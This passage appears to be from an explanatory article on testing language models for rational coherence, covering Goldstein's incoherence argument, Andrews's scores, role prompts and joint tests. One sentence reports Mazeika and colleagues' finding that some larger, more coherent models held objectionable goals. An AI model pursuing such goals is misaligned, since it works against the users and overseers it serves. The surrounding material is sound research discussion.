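The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that language models can never be ideally rational. A model picks the words most likely to come next, and the most likely description of an action needn't describe the action with the highest expected value. He concludes that a model's predictions must be incoherent somewhere, which exposes it to a sure loss, and that its choices must be intransitive somewhere, which exposes it to a money pump. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't show how large these faults are, which Andrews's scores do measure. Every finite reasoner is also incoherent somewhere, for example about some of the digits of π. The argument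 also seems weaker for a system that checks its answers before giving them, since a few lines of code can detect that probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50 for incompatible outcomes add up to more than 1.

Andrews stresses that a perfect score wouldn't make a model accurate or good. A model could consistently give rain tomorrow a probability of 1, rank rain as the best possible outcome, and pass every test. Mazeika and colleagues reported that some of the larger, more coherent models had objectionable goals. What counts as a fault also depends on the choice of theorem. Under subjective expected utility, Ann's caution about Ellsberg's urn is a fault, though some people would want a model to be cautious when the chances are unknown.

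Results also depend on the role the prompt assigns. A model asked to play a cautious pensioner and then a gambler should give different answers, so Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions. Even a fixed role can affect the score. He cites Wen (2025), who found that telling a model to answer as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its budget choices much less consistent. If a model answers the same problem differently when the words or their order change, however, Andrews counts this as incoherence, and he would include several phrasings in the test. Ramsey's remark about choices that depend on how the options are offered supports this view.

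The most informative test of an agent's probabilities is a joint one, which checks whether a single probability function and a single utility function together fit its bets. In August 2026, Andrews wrote that nobody appeared to have run such a test on a language model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues and Tak and colleagues examined expected utility without a joint test, and Yamin and colleagues relied on stated probabilities. In follow-up work, Yamin and colleagues used models' choices in diagnosis tasks to estimate their utilities, and studied how to steer a model towards the aims its user specifies.
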